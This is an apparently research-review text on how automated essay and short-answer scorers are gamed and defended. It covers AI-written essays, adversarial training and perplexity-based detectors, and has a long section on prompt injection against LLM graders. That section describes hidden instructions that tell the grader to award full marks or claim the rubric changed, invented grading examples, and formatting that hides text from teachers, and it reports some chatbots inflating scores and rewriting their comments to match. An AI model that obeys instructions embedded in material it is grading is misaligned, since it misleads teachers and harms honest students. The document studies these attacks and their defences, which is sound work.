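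Developers could add model-written essays to a scorer's training data. In *Augmenting AI scoring of essays with GPT-generated responses*, Zhang, Badola and colleagues (2026) found that scorers trained with essays by GPT-4 and GPT-4o performed comparably to scorers trained on student essays, although results varied with the question and the amount of training data. They had GPT imitate student writing to supplement scarce student essays. The results are useful evidence for that purpose, but they do not show that retraining corrects inflated scores for polished AI essays.

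Correcting those scores would require human marks for the added essays. This is feasible, since Wolfe and Barber had human raters score simulated student essays in *Calibrating Generative AI To Produce Realistic Essays For Data Augmentation*. The 2,000 GRE essays already have human scores. A developer could retrain on some of them, then check whether the gap shrinks on essays by models left out of the training and whether student essays are still scored as accurately. Retraining may improve a feature-based engine little if none of its features distinguish a well-reasoned essay from a merely tidy one.

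Hao proposes screening out AI-written essays before scoring where the rules forbid AI. Unlike retraining, screening addresses authorship directly, but Zhong and colleagues expect detection to become less accurate when people revise the text. Supervised exams can restrict access to AI tools, so Hao considers the problem most relevant to unsupervised assignments.

Hao also wants future scorers to give more weight to evidence, reasoning and depth of analysis. That would address the cause of the e-rater gap more directly, but the article includes no test of such a scorer. Originality would be harder to add, because human marks for it may be too inconsistent to train on. In Park and Han's study, agreement between individual readers (where 1 is perfect) was below 0.2 for both creativity criteria, compared with 0.61 for the total score.

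## Hidden instructions in student work read by language model graders

In prompt injection, a student's submission contains text, usually telling the grader to award a high score, that an LLM grader treats as an instruction instead of as work to be graded. Unlike a universal trigger, an injection works through its meaning, so it has little effect on the trained scorers in earlier sections, which don't follow written instructions and would score the added sentence like any other.

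### Why the weakness exists

An LLM grader receives its instructions, the rubric and the student's answer as one sequence of text. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, the study of Estonian exams, the model received the rubric and the essay as a single input, with only quotation marks to set the essay apart. The model is trained to follow instructions in its input, and nothing in the sequence strictly prevents it from following one that a student wrote. Developers can mark where the answer begins and ends, or train the model to give their own instructions priority, but these measures only make it less likely to follow a student's instructions.

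*When AI Is Fooled* (Milani, Franzoni and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to older attacks in which someone types database commands into a web form. Database software can largely prevent those attacks by receiving commands and data separately, but language models have no equally reliable way to separate the two. OWASP, which publishes rankings of software security risks, put prompt injection first on its 2025 list for applications built on language models.

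A student can inject an instruction for the grader to award full marks or act as a lenient teacher, a claim that the rubric or the question has changed, or invented examples of generous grading. A teacher who read the answer would notice most of these. However, Milani and colleagues point out that a student can format text so that people overlook it on the page, while the model still receives it from the file.

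### Gains on real exam answers

The Estonian study included a small test of this weakness. The researchers added one sentence to the end of each of 100 randomly chosen ninth-grade essays and had GPT-4.1 grade them with no protective instructions. Scores rose by an average of 6.43 points out of 27, with gains ranging from 2 to 16 points. Because every essay gained, random variation between runs can't explain the result.

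The average gain understates the injection's effect, because many essays already had fairly high scores and little room to rise. Human raters gave the full set of ninth-grade essays an average of 16.1 points, and GPT-4.1's average was 1.7 points higher. If the 100 essays were typical of that set, they could gain about 9 more points on average, and the injection raised their scores by roughly 70% of that amount. The researchers describe this as a small investigation, not a systematic analysis, and it covers only one model and one injected sentence.

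In August 2025, Milani and colleagues tested six consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, on 32 real answers to a business exam question scored from 0 to 12. Some of the hidden instructions were to give at least a pass, and others were to give a score in the top grade band. When the researchers submitted answers one at a time, every attack reached its target on every chatbot. Average gains ranged from 1.4 to 2.3 points for the pass instructions and from 3.8 to 5.6 points for the top-band instructions.

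When the researchers submitted the whole class's answers together, the injections that asked for the top band succeeded in only 9% to 63% of cases, depending on the chatbot, and raised scores by 0.4 to 2.0 points. Cheating students gained less this way than when answers were graded separately, in part because the chatbots graded more generously even without an injection, which left less room for a gain. The comments on the class's work did become less consistent, but the researchers' claim that grading answers together amplifies the distortion does not hold for the cheating student's score.

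### Success rates and average gains

Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Automatic Grading Systems*. They collected 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions. More than 20 of the questions came from university classes on artificial intelligence, and the rest covered essay writing, chemistry and earth science. They assumed that a student submits each answer once, doesn't know the rubric or the model, and must use the same injected text for every question.

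The attacks used instructions written by people, instructions written by another language model, and long passages containing dozens of invented grading examples. Their average success rate across the five graders was 56.9%. The invented examples worked best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 held the first two kinds to success rates below 10% but was still vulnerable to the examples.

The study counts any rise in the score as a success, so random variation between runs inflates the success rate. It gives no baseline for unchanged answers. The measure can also understate the rate, because an answer that already has full marks can't score higher and so counts as a failure.

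The average gain is more informative than the share of scores raised. On the questions about artificial intelligence, the human-written instructions raised 84% of Gemini 3 Flash's scores, and the average gain over all answers was 20% of the scale. On one of the sets of school science questions, they raised 87% of the scores, but the average gain was 76% of the scale, almost four times as large. Part of that difference may come from the original scores, since low scores have more room to rise.

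The same instructions raised every score given by Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), by an average of 40% to 83% of the scale depending on the set of questions. With protective instructions in place, text written by another language model raised 20% of Llama's scores, which counted as successes, but lowered the average score by 4.6% of the scale.

### Attacks that a student could not carry out

An earlier experiment was less like a real exam. In *GradingAttack*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which marked answers as correct or incorrect. Four of the five datasets consist of mathematics questions without student answers, so the researchers used answers from 42 language models. The fifth contains real students' answers to school science questions.

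An attack counted as successful when the grader's output contained the verdict the attacker wanted. Text that told the grader to play a role succeeded in 38% to 49% of cases on average, depending on the dataset. Character strings found by searching for ones that push the model towards a verdict, a method similar to the search for universal triggers, succeeded in 15% to 28%.

Individual models differed widely from these averages. On the real science answers, the role-play text succeeded in 3% of cases with the basic version of Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters), 76% with the version trained to follow instructions, and over 99% with a larger instruction-trained version. The training that makes a language model useful as a grader can therefore also make it easier to manipulate. It doesn't always do so, since the text succeeded in only 5% of cases with an instruction-trained Llama model.

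The success rates overstate how often a student could succeed. For the main results, the researchers put the role-play text at the end of the grading prompt, after the teacher's instructions, but a student controls only the answer. On questions from the 2023 Chinese university entrance exam, the success rate was 49% with the text at the end of the prompt and between 15% and 30% with the text attached to the student's answer.

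The researchers also wanted attacks that would be hard to detect from the grader's overall accuracy. They therefore considered changing some verdicts from correct to incorrect as well as the reverse, which no student would want for their own answers. Their "camouflage" score combines the success rate $ASR$ with $r$, the grader's accuracy after the attack divided by its accuracy before, capped at 0.99. With the settings they chose, it simplifies to

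$$CAS = \frac{\sqrt{ASR}}{\pi\sqrt{r(1-r)}}$$

This formula gives the same result for $r = 0.99$ and $r = 0.01$, so it rates an attack that destroys nearly all of the grader's accuracy and one that barely affects it as equally well hidden. It makes sense only for attacks that leave at least half of the original accuracy.

Li, Filippov and colleagues criticise *GradingAttack* for measuring success by reductions in accuracy when students want higher scores, and for assuming that attackers can adapt their text to each question. They add that exam candidates rarely have the information or computing power to do this. The criticism is partly inaccurate, because *GradingAttack* measures success by the targeted verdict and uses the same role-play text for every question. But the broader objection is sound, and the placement of the text, which the critics don't mention, is an even better reason not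 to apply the headline rates to students.

### Why stronger models did better

The most reassuring results come from *This is an Excellent Paper*, a study from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran about 40,000 grading trials on 72 student papers and 72 professional research papers. They tested two simple injections, a single sentence and a long paragraph, and placed each at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. They repeated every combination ten times, which greatly reduces the effect of random variation.

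Hidden instructions raised the scores given by Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point on the study's ten-point scale. Claude's scores barely changed. Of the three, only Gemini's rose substantially, by more than 10 percentage points under some conditions on the longer research papers. Scores from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average.

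This is far from a success rate of 56.9%, but the studies conflict less than they appear to, partly because the first figure is an average gain and the second counts any rise. Li, Filippov and colleagues also used smaller models from the same companies, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and the Wharton study did not test anything like their most effective text, the long series of invented examples. Both studies found that plain instructions had little effect on a Claude model.

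The choice of model therefore matters, because small, cheap models were generally the easiest to manipulate and a school that grades thousands of answers has a financial reason to use one. The Wharton result is good evidence that a strong model will usually resist a simple injection from a student, but Wanjura and colleagues warn that more sophisticated text could have larger effects.

### Protective instructions

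The simplest defence is to warn the grader. Li, Filippov and colleagues tested instructions that told the model to treat everything in the student's answer as untrusted, to disregard attempts at manipulation, or to use only the official rubric, as well as a combination of all three. These instructions reduced the effect of human-written injections and invented examples. The average attack success rate still stayed above 30% for most graders, but not for Claude.

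The position of the warning may matter. In Qwen3 (4 billion parameters), a warning placed before the student's answer reduced the model's attention to the injected text by 54.5%, compared with about 28% and 32% for two warnings placed after it. Attention measures how much the model draws on each part of its input and is only indirect evidence of what determines the score.

Protective instructions seem to do little harm to honest students. The researchers report that scores for ordinary answers changed by less than 1%. Their formula averages the size of the changes regardless of direction, so this figure should include random variation between runs. If so, that variation was tiny, and chance can explain little of the success rates above. But the figure is surprisingly low, since Sunkavalli's results for Brazilian essays imply that two runs on the same essay differ by about 5% of the scale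 on average. The calculation may therefore have let increases and decreases cancel out.

### Filters and what happens to a caught answer

A filter is a separate model that checks each answer for injected instructions before the grader scores it. The best one in the study, PIGuard, caught 94% of the answers with injections written by people, 88% of those with injections written by another language model, and 78% of those with invented grading examples. Another filter caught 96% of the first kind but only 7% of the second and 3% of the third. A good result on familiar injections is therefore weak evidence that a filter will catch new ones.

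PIGuard also missed about a quarter of the human-written injections in essays, but caught nearly all of those in the three sets of shorter answers. Perhaps the filter processes only a limited length of text, or an injection is harder to detect among several hundred ordinary words.

The table compares the two defences. Each cell gives the share of scores that rose, followed by the average change as a percentage of the scale.

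| Grader | Human-written text, protective instructions | Human-written text, PIGuard | Invented examples, protective instructions | Invented examples, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54%, +10.5 | 6%, +2.6 | 73%, +11.9 | 15%, +4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56%, +32.0 | 22%, +5.1 | 56%, +20.7 | 23%, +7.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3%, −3.0 | 1%, +0.1 | 40%, +12.0 | 16%, +6.1 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 23%, +3.8 | 4%, +0.7 | 84%, +40.0 | 17%, +8.5 |
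| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 95%, +55.0 | 7%, +2.3 | 73%, +29.7 | 18%, +5.1 |

The filter looks far better in a comparison that favours it. Whenever PIGuard caught an injection, the researchers gave the answer the score it had received before they added the injected text. A school has no such score, so someone would have to remove the injected text and grade the rest, or mark the answer by hand. Li, Filippov and colleagues acknowledge this extra work.

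The published figures imply that PIGuard flags only roughly 0.4% of honest answers, but even this rate could be a problem. Nearly every flag in the main tests was correct because about half of the answers contained an injection. Such cheating would presumably be much rarer in a real exam. If 100 of 10,000 answers contained invented examples, the filter would catch 78 and also flag about 40 honest answers, so about a third of the flagged students would be innocent. Checking 118 answers by hand is manageable, but automatically giving them all zero would be unfair.

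The grader's comments can also reveal an injection. Li, Filippov and colleagues found that after a successful attack, the grader's reasoning often mentioned the new instruction, so they added a second filter for such remarks. In tests by Milani and colleagues, Grok gave one failing answer a 9 out of 12 while still describing it as incomplete and poorly structured. Attacks on Copilot were harder to detect because its comments changed to match the higher grade. Its comment on one answer changed from "poor structure" to a statement that the answer addressed the key points.

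A grader that resists an injection is unlikely to report it. In the Wharton study, the three stronger models mentioned the injected text in only 1.4% of trials, and GPT-4o mini never did. Schools that want to know whether students are attempting injections would need to search submissions for injected text, ideally in the plain text the model receives, where formatting can't hide it.

### Cases in schools and universities

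There appears to be no published, confirmed case of a student secretly using prompt injection to get a higher grade. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since a successful attempt would probably go unnoticed.

OpenAI's *the assignment was to hack the grader* describes an exercise at Duke University in which Brinnae Bent has students try to persuade or trick a chatbot into giving them an A, which she has told it not to do. The grade they get from the chatbot is their real grade for the assignment. Some students rely on persistence or describe how hard they worked, while others use prompt injection. Their success is weak evidence of what would happen with a single exam submission, because they can keep trying and the exercise uses GPT-4o mini, the weakest model in the Wharton study.

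The closest documented case of secret use comes from academic publishing. Schneier on Security's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* relays a report that 17 research papers, with lead authors at 14 institutions, contained hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for positive reviews. Programming courses may face the same risk as written exams. *How to Trick Your AI TA* (2025) assembled about 25,000 manipulated code submissions to test six language models as graders.

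Teachers have used hidden instructions too. According to TechSpot's *Professor's invisible prompt trap catches 32 students cheating on their midterm* (2026), Jason Gibson, a history professor at Alcorn State University, hid one in an exam question to catch students who pasted the question into a chatbot.

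## Training on perturbed answers and detecting them

Many of the failures in earlier sections probably occurred because the training data contained no perturbed answers. Developers can add some and retrain the scorer, or leave the scorer unchanged and use a separate detector to identify perturbed answers.

### Adversarial training step by step

A developer first generates perturbed answers, for example by shuffling the sentences of the training essays. The developer labels each one with the lowest score, a reduced score or, if the edit is harmless, the original score. The developer then retrains the scorer on the perturbed and ordinary answers together, and tests it on ordinary answers, new answers perturbed in the same way, and answers with a kind of perturbation that was not in the training data.

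The last test matters most, because students may use a trick that the developer hasn't thought of. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that protection against one attack often doesn't extend to another. They studied programs that score text for search engines and chatbot training, not essay scorers. The table gives attack success rates for a reranker, a program that sorts search results by relevance.

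| Training | Repeated character and word edits | One inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 94.2% | 21.1% |
| Character and word edits | 75.6% | 23.0% |
| Inserted text | 96.2% | 0.2% |
| Several attacks combined | 80.8% | 0.3% |

Combined training gave protection against both attacks, and the reranker also became slightly better at ordinary search.

Tamber and colleagues did not need an exact label for each altered text. For most attacks, they added a penalty that applies only when the altered text $r'$ scores higher than the original $r$:

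$$\text{total error} = \text{ordinary error} + w \cdot \max\bigl(0,\; f(r') - f(r)\bigr)^2$$

Here $f$ is the scorer and $w$ sets the weight of the penalty. An essay scorer trained this way would learn not to reward nonsense, and the developer wouldn't have to decide how many points nonsense should lose. But the penalty is zero when the score stays the same, so it wouldn't correct overstability unless the developer also required a minimum drop in score.

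### The toolkit's attempt

Kabra and colleagues retrained essay scorers on five types of perturbation from their toolkit, choosing those on which human and machine scores differed most. They used equal numbers of original and perturbed answers, and labeled the perturbed ones by subtracting the average human deduction from the original scores. They then tested the scorers on the same type of perturbation and on other types.

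They report only marginal improvement after retraining, and even that may be overstated. They treat higher values on all four of their measures as an improvement, but one measure is the share of damaged answers whose scores rose. They report that this share increased after retraining, most of all for the kind of damage used in training. If so, the damage would have raised more students' scores than before, although the average increase was smaller.

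Singla and colleagues later described adversarial training as ineffective for essay scorers and built detectors instead. But Ding and colleagues, whose study is one of the two that Singla's group cites, found adversarial training to be the best of their countermeasures for short answers.

### The medical exam grader

Adversarial training worked much better on a short-answer grader from the National Board of Medical Examiners. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues had 36,735 real answers to 71 questions, written by 24,235 medical students in the United States and Canada. Their matching grader, ACTA, is trained to represent answers similarly when they share a label and differently when they don't. Its F1 on real answers was 0.98.

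The researchers simulated 14,657 answers made of words from the case description, 573 summaries of the case, and 584 lists that mixed a correct answer with a plausible wrong one. In one experiment, they trained the grader on 70% of each kind and tested it on the rest. In another, they trained it on two kinds and tested it on the third. The table gives the false positive rates.

| Simulated answers | No adversarial training | Same kind in training | Kind left out of training |
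|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Summary of the case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Correct and wrong answers listed together | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

When the training data included the same kind of answer, all three rates fell sharply, and F1 on real answers stayed high. The results for summaries and lists are less precise than they look. Each test set had only about 175 answers, so rates of 3.6% and 4.1% correspond to six or seven accepted answers.

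The grader became much better at rejecting lists but no better at rejecting words copied from the question. It had not trained on either kind of attack.

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues suggest that training on attacks that often succeed protects more than training on weaker ones, but their own figures don't fit this well. The biggest improvement was against lists, and it came from training on the two weaker attacks. Training on lists and summaries didn't improve robustness to copied words.

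The amount of training data may be a better explanation. Leaving out the copied words removes 14,657 of the 15,814 simulated answers, so the grader would have had at most 1,157 to learn from. In the other two cases, it could have had more than 15,000. Repeating the experiment with the same number of simulated answers in each case would distinguish between the two explanations.

Training on so many additional incorrect answers could also make the grader more likely to reject unusual answers. The high F1 rules out serious harm to ordinary answers, but the grader might still wrongly reject rarer honest ones. For one question, the exam accepts both "Guillain-Barré syndrome" and "acute immune-mediated polyneuropathy". A student who wrote both would be right, but the answer would look like a list. The study gives no separate error rate for such answers, though its authors warn against penalising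 legitimate strategies and the language of non-native speakers.

They also combined ACTA with four BERT models pre-trained on medical or scientific text, once by majority vote and once by ridge regression, which fits a weighted formula while keeping the weights small. With all three attacks in training, ridge regression reduced the false positive rates to 1.4%, 2.9% and 3.5%. For attacks left out of training, the rates were 4.0%, 2.9% and 6.8%. Ridge regression was the only method that clearly improved on the original 6.1% for unfamiliar copied words, but neither combination beat ACTA alone on unfamiliar lists.

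GPT-4 had almost the opposite weaknesses. Given only the question and the answer, it accepted 11% of the answers made of copied words, 3% of the summaries and 1% of the lists. The researchers tested only 100 answers of each kind, so the true rate for lists could be around 5%, no better than the retrained grader's. GPT-4 also graded only 93% of the real answers correctly.

GPT-4's explanations suggest that different attacks succeeded for different reasons. When an answer consisted of random words, GPT-4 sometimes inferred the diagnosis from the question and then credited the student with it. With summaries, a matching keyword could be enough. GPT-4 accepted "Man on anti-malaria drugs shows signs of hemolysis" because it mentioned hemolysis, although the correct answer was hemolysis due to G6PD deficiency. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the newer Qwen model in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*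 rejected over 90% of replacement texts that contained instructions to mark them correct.

### Phrase changes that keep the score

Adversarial training can also teach a scorer to ignore changes. In *Phrase-Level Adversarial Training for Mitigating Bias in Neural Network-based Automatic Essay Scoring*, Philip and Tashu (2024) altered phrases in essays and kept the original scores as labels.

Their method picks out an essay's most important sentences and finds the most distinctive word in each. It masks that word and a few neighbouring words, and BART, a language model that can fill gaps in text, writes a replacement phrase. A filter then keeps the replacement $q$ in sentence $s$ only if it is sufficiently more typical of the essay's own score $y$ than of any other score:

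$$\frac{L(s,q,y)}{\max_{\tilde{y} \neq y} L(s,q,\tilde{y})} > \delta$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood of the phrase according to a language model adapted to essays with a given score, and $\delta$ is a threshold.

The table gives the average QWK on ASAP questions 2 to 5, with 30% of the words in each chosen sentence masked and one altered essay added for every two originals. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT, and the other two scorers are recurrent networks that process the text in both directions.

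| Scorer | Ordinary essays | Altered essays added to the test | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.731 | 0.630 | 0.788 |
| LSTM | 0.745 | 0.628 | 0.795 |
| GRU | 0.740 | 0.618 | 0.792 |

The retrained scorers did better on the mixture than the original scorers had on ordinary essays, which is suspiciously good. On question 5, DistilBERT reached 0.907, although two human raters agree at only 0.753. The filter tends to keep phrases typical of the essay's score, so the altered essays may contain extra clues to their labels. Philip and Tashu also don't make clear whether versions of the same essay could appear in both the training and test data.

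Even if the gains are real, they don't show that the scorer would handle shuffled or false essays better, because training on phrase substitutions teaches it to keep scores stable, while those essays require it to become more sensitive. Suppose an overstable scorer gives an essay 8 out of 10 and never changes that score. If a phrase is substituted and the label stays at 8, the scorer has no error to correct. If the essay is shuffled and the label drops to 6, the squared error is 4, and training pushes the scorer to react more to the change.

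Giving an altered essay the wrong label can make overstability worse. A gap-filling model might change "books should stay on the shelves" to "books should leave the shelves" in an essay that argues for keeping them. If the label stays the same, the scorer learns to ignore the contradiction. No human raters checked whether the altered essays in this study still deserved their original scores. To make a scorer both stable and sensitive, a developer needs a training set that includes both harmless edits with unchanged labels and harmful edits with lower labels.

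### Detecting trigger words from their attributions

A detector flags suspicious answers without changing the scorer. The coherence network of Farag and colleagues does this for shuffled essays. Singla and colleagues built a small LSTM to detect universal triggers, whose words received about three times the attribution of words in normal essays. The LSTM takes the attribution of every word in order and predicts whether the essay contains a trigger.

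They used different triggers for training and testing, so the detector couldn't succeed by memorising them. Its accuracy averaged 94.3% on 600 test essays per question. The table gives their results for BERT attributions on three questions. The last column is calculated from the others, since half of the test essays contained triggers.

| Question | Accuracy | Trigger essays caught | Flags that were correct | Honest essays flagged |
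|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 99% | 84% | about 19% |
| 6 | 94% | 96% | 90% | about 11% |
| 8 | 99% | 100% | 96% | about 4% |

The detector caught nearly every trigger but flagged far too many honest essays on question 2. A comparison model that used BERT's internal vectors instead of attributions was much less accurate, at 71% on question 2 and 60% on question 8.

An attacker who knew about the detector could search for words that raise the score without receiving unusually high attributions. The researchers didn't test such an attack.

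### Detecting unusual language with perplexity

For overstability, Singla and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) gives the usual definition, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood. For a text of $N$ tokens $d_1, \ldots, d_N$, this is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(d_i \mid d_1,\ldots,d_{i-1})\right)$$

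If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Less predictable text has a higher value.

The researchers trained GPT-2 further on ordinary essays and calculated the perplexity of each one. They then used an isolation forest to decide which values were abnormal. This method repeatedly splits the data at random points until each value is alone. Unusual values have few neighbours, so it takes fewer splits to isolate them. The anomaly score is

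$$s(x,n) = 2^{-E(h(x))/c(n)}$$

Here $E(h(x))$ is the average number of splits needed to isolate essay $x$, and $c(n)$ is the number expected for a data set of $n$ essays. With 256 essays, $c(n)$ is about 10.2. An essay isolated after four splits scores 0.76, while one that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5.

The forest needs only normal essays for training. The researchers set it to treat 1% of them as anomalies, and it flagged just under 1% of new normal essays on the three questions they report. The table gives the share of damaged essays it caught.

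| Question | Shuffled | Words replaced | BABEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 82.5% | 100% |
| 6 | 98% | 80% | 100% |
| 8 | 98.9% | 83% | 100% |

These results do not include false statements, which perplexity is poorly suited to detecting. "The world is flat" is short, grammatical and made of common words. Suppose a 350-word essay has an average negative log-likelihood of 4 per word, which is a perplexity of 55. Adding this sentence would raise the perplexity only to 57, even if each of its four words had twice the average negative log-likelihood. A fluent off-topic essay or a memorised one could also go undetected.

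Low perplexity isn't a sign of quality either. Among a few examples in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a repetitive text had one of the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence that used "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest. An isolation forest can flag perplexities that are too low as well as too high, but a partly repetitive essay could still fall within the normal range.

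Perplexity also depends on the writer's command of the language. *Learning to Write Rationally* (2024) found that words became less predictable as non-native writers became more proficient. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) found that AI-text detectors wrongly flagged many TOEFL essays because their perplexity was low. An essay detector that flags very low or very high perplexity could therefore flag honest students for writing unusually simply or well.

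### The company pilot

Singla and colleagues also tested their detectors at a language testing company, where three experts and 20 test-takers tried to fool the scorer. The detectors caught 92% of attempts that used repetition, trigger words, invented words or meaningless text, with an average F1 of 0.89. They caught only 52% of attempts that used bad grammar or partly repeated questions, with an F1 of 0.48.

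By these averages, about 86% of flags were correct in the first group and 45% in the second. The lower figure is unsurprising, because honest students also make grammatical mistakes and repeat parts of the question. The researchers conclude that the scorer itself should handle these cases, which is sensible because bad grammar may deserve a lower score whether or not the student meant to cheat.

### One gamed answer in 200

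Detection tests often contain as many damaged answers as honest ones, but real exams probably don't. If $b$ is the share of gamed answers, $r$ the share of them that the detector catches and $f$ the share of honest answers it flags, the proportion of correct flags is

$$\frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

If 1 answer in 200 is gamed, an exam with 10,000 answers has 50 gamed answers and 9,950 honest ones. The table applies the detection rates above to this exam, assuming that perplexity flags 1% of honest answers.

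| Detector and attack | Gamed answers caught | Honest answers flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, triggers on question 2 | 50 | 1,880 | 3% |
| Attributions, triggers on question 8 | 50 | 415 | 11% |
| Perplexity, shuffled sentences | 49 | 100 | 33% |
| Perplexity, replaced words | 41 | 100 | 29% |

On question 2, 84% of flags are correct in the balanced test, but only 3% are correct in the exam. For 90% to be correct in the exam, the detector would have to flag no more than about one honest answer in 1,800. A test with 300 honest essays is far too small to verify that rate.

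The same arithmetic applies to injection filters and any other detector of rare cheating. In this example, if an exam automatically gives flagged answers zero, most of the students it punishes are honest. If people score the flagged answers instead, an honest student loses at most some time.

Human scoring costs money, so the budget may determine how many answers a detector can flag. *Neural network approach to classifying alarming student responses to online assessment* (Ormerod and Harris, 2018) describes a system designed to find as many answers as possible that suggest a student is in danger, when a team can read only a fixed percentage of all answers. A gaming detector could work the same way, sending the most suspicious 2% to human scorers, or 200 answers in the example.

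Scoring an answer is also easier than judging its writer's intentions. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) notes that exam data usually don't record which unusual responses are genuine. It recommends using several indicators and aiming for valid scores instead of trying to identify cheaters.

### Test-takers who adapt

Pearson, which runs the Pearson Test of English, has published a rare account of a detector in a live exam. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to catch essays built from memorised templates, which are ready-made texts with gaps for the topic. Coaching companies and social media influencers promote these templates as a route to high scores.

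The researchers' detector compares each essay with a list of templates and with the question, allowing small differences in wording. It then counts the words that match neither and uses these counts to decide whether the writer relied heavily on a template. The researchers avoided training BERT directly on the essays because it might learn only the templates in the training data. With their detector, staff can add new templates to the list without retraining.

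In a test of 106 essays, the detector flagged 32 of the 55 heavily templated ones and none of the other 51. Pearson accepted the missed cases to avoid penalising honest writers. Because only 51 essays were not heavily templated, the true false-flag rate could still be nearly 6%, so it is reassuring that staff also check a sample of flagged essays by hand.

People also make mistakes when checking for templates. Two people who judged whether 4,000 essays used templates agreed on 77% of them, with a kappa of 0.45. Raters often give a writer the benefit of the doubt the first time they see a template, and recognise it only after reading nearly the same words in other essays.

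After Pearson released the detector, the share of essays it flagged steadily fell. Recent essays and social media posts showed that many test-takers had switched to new templates rather than stopped using them. Each later update raised the detection rate until test-takers adapted again. Samant and colleagues don't publish the percentages, so the size of these changes is unknown.

The changes in coaching advice were more encouraging. Coaches increasingly warned in online videos that a template alone would not earn a high score, and told test-takers to write about the actual question, fill its gaps with more than single words and avoid language errors.
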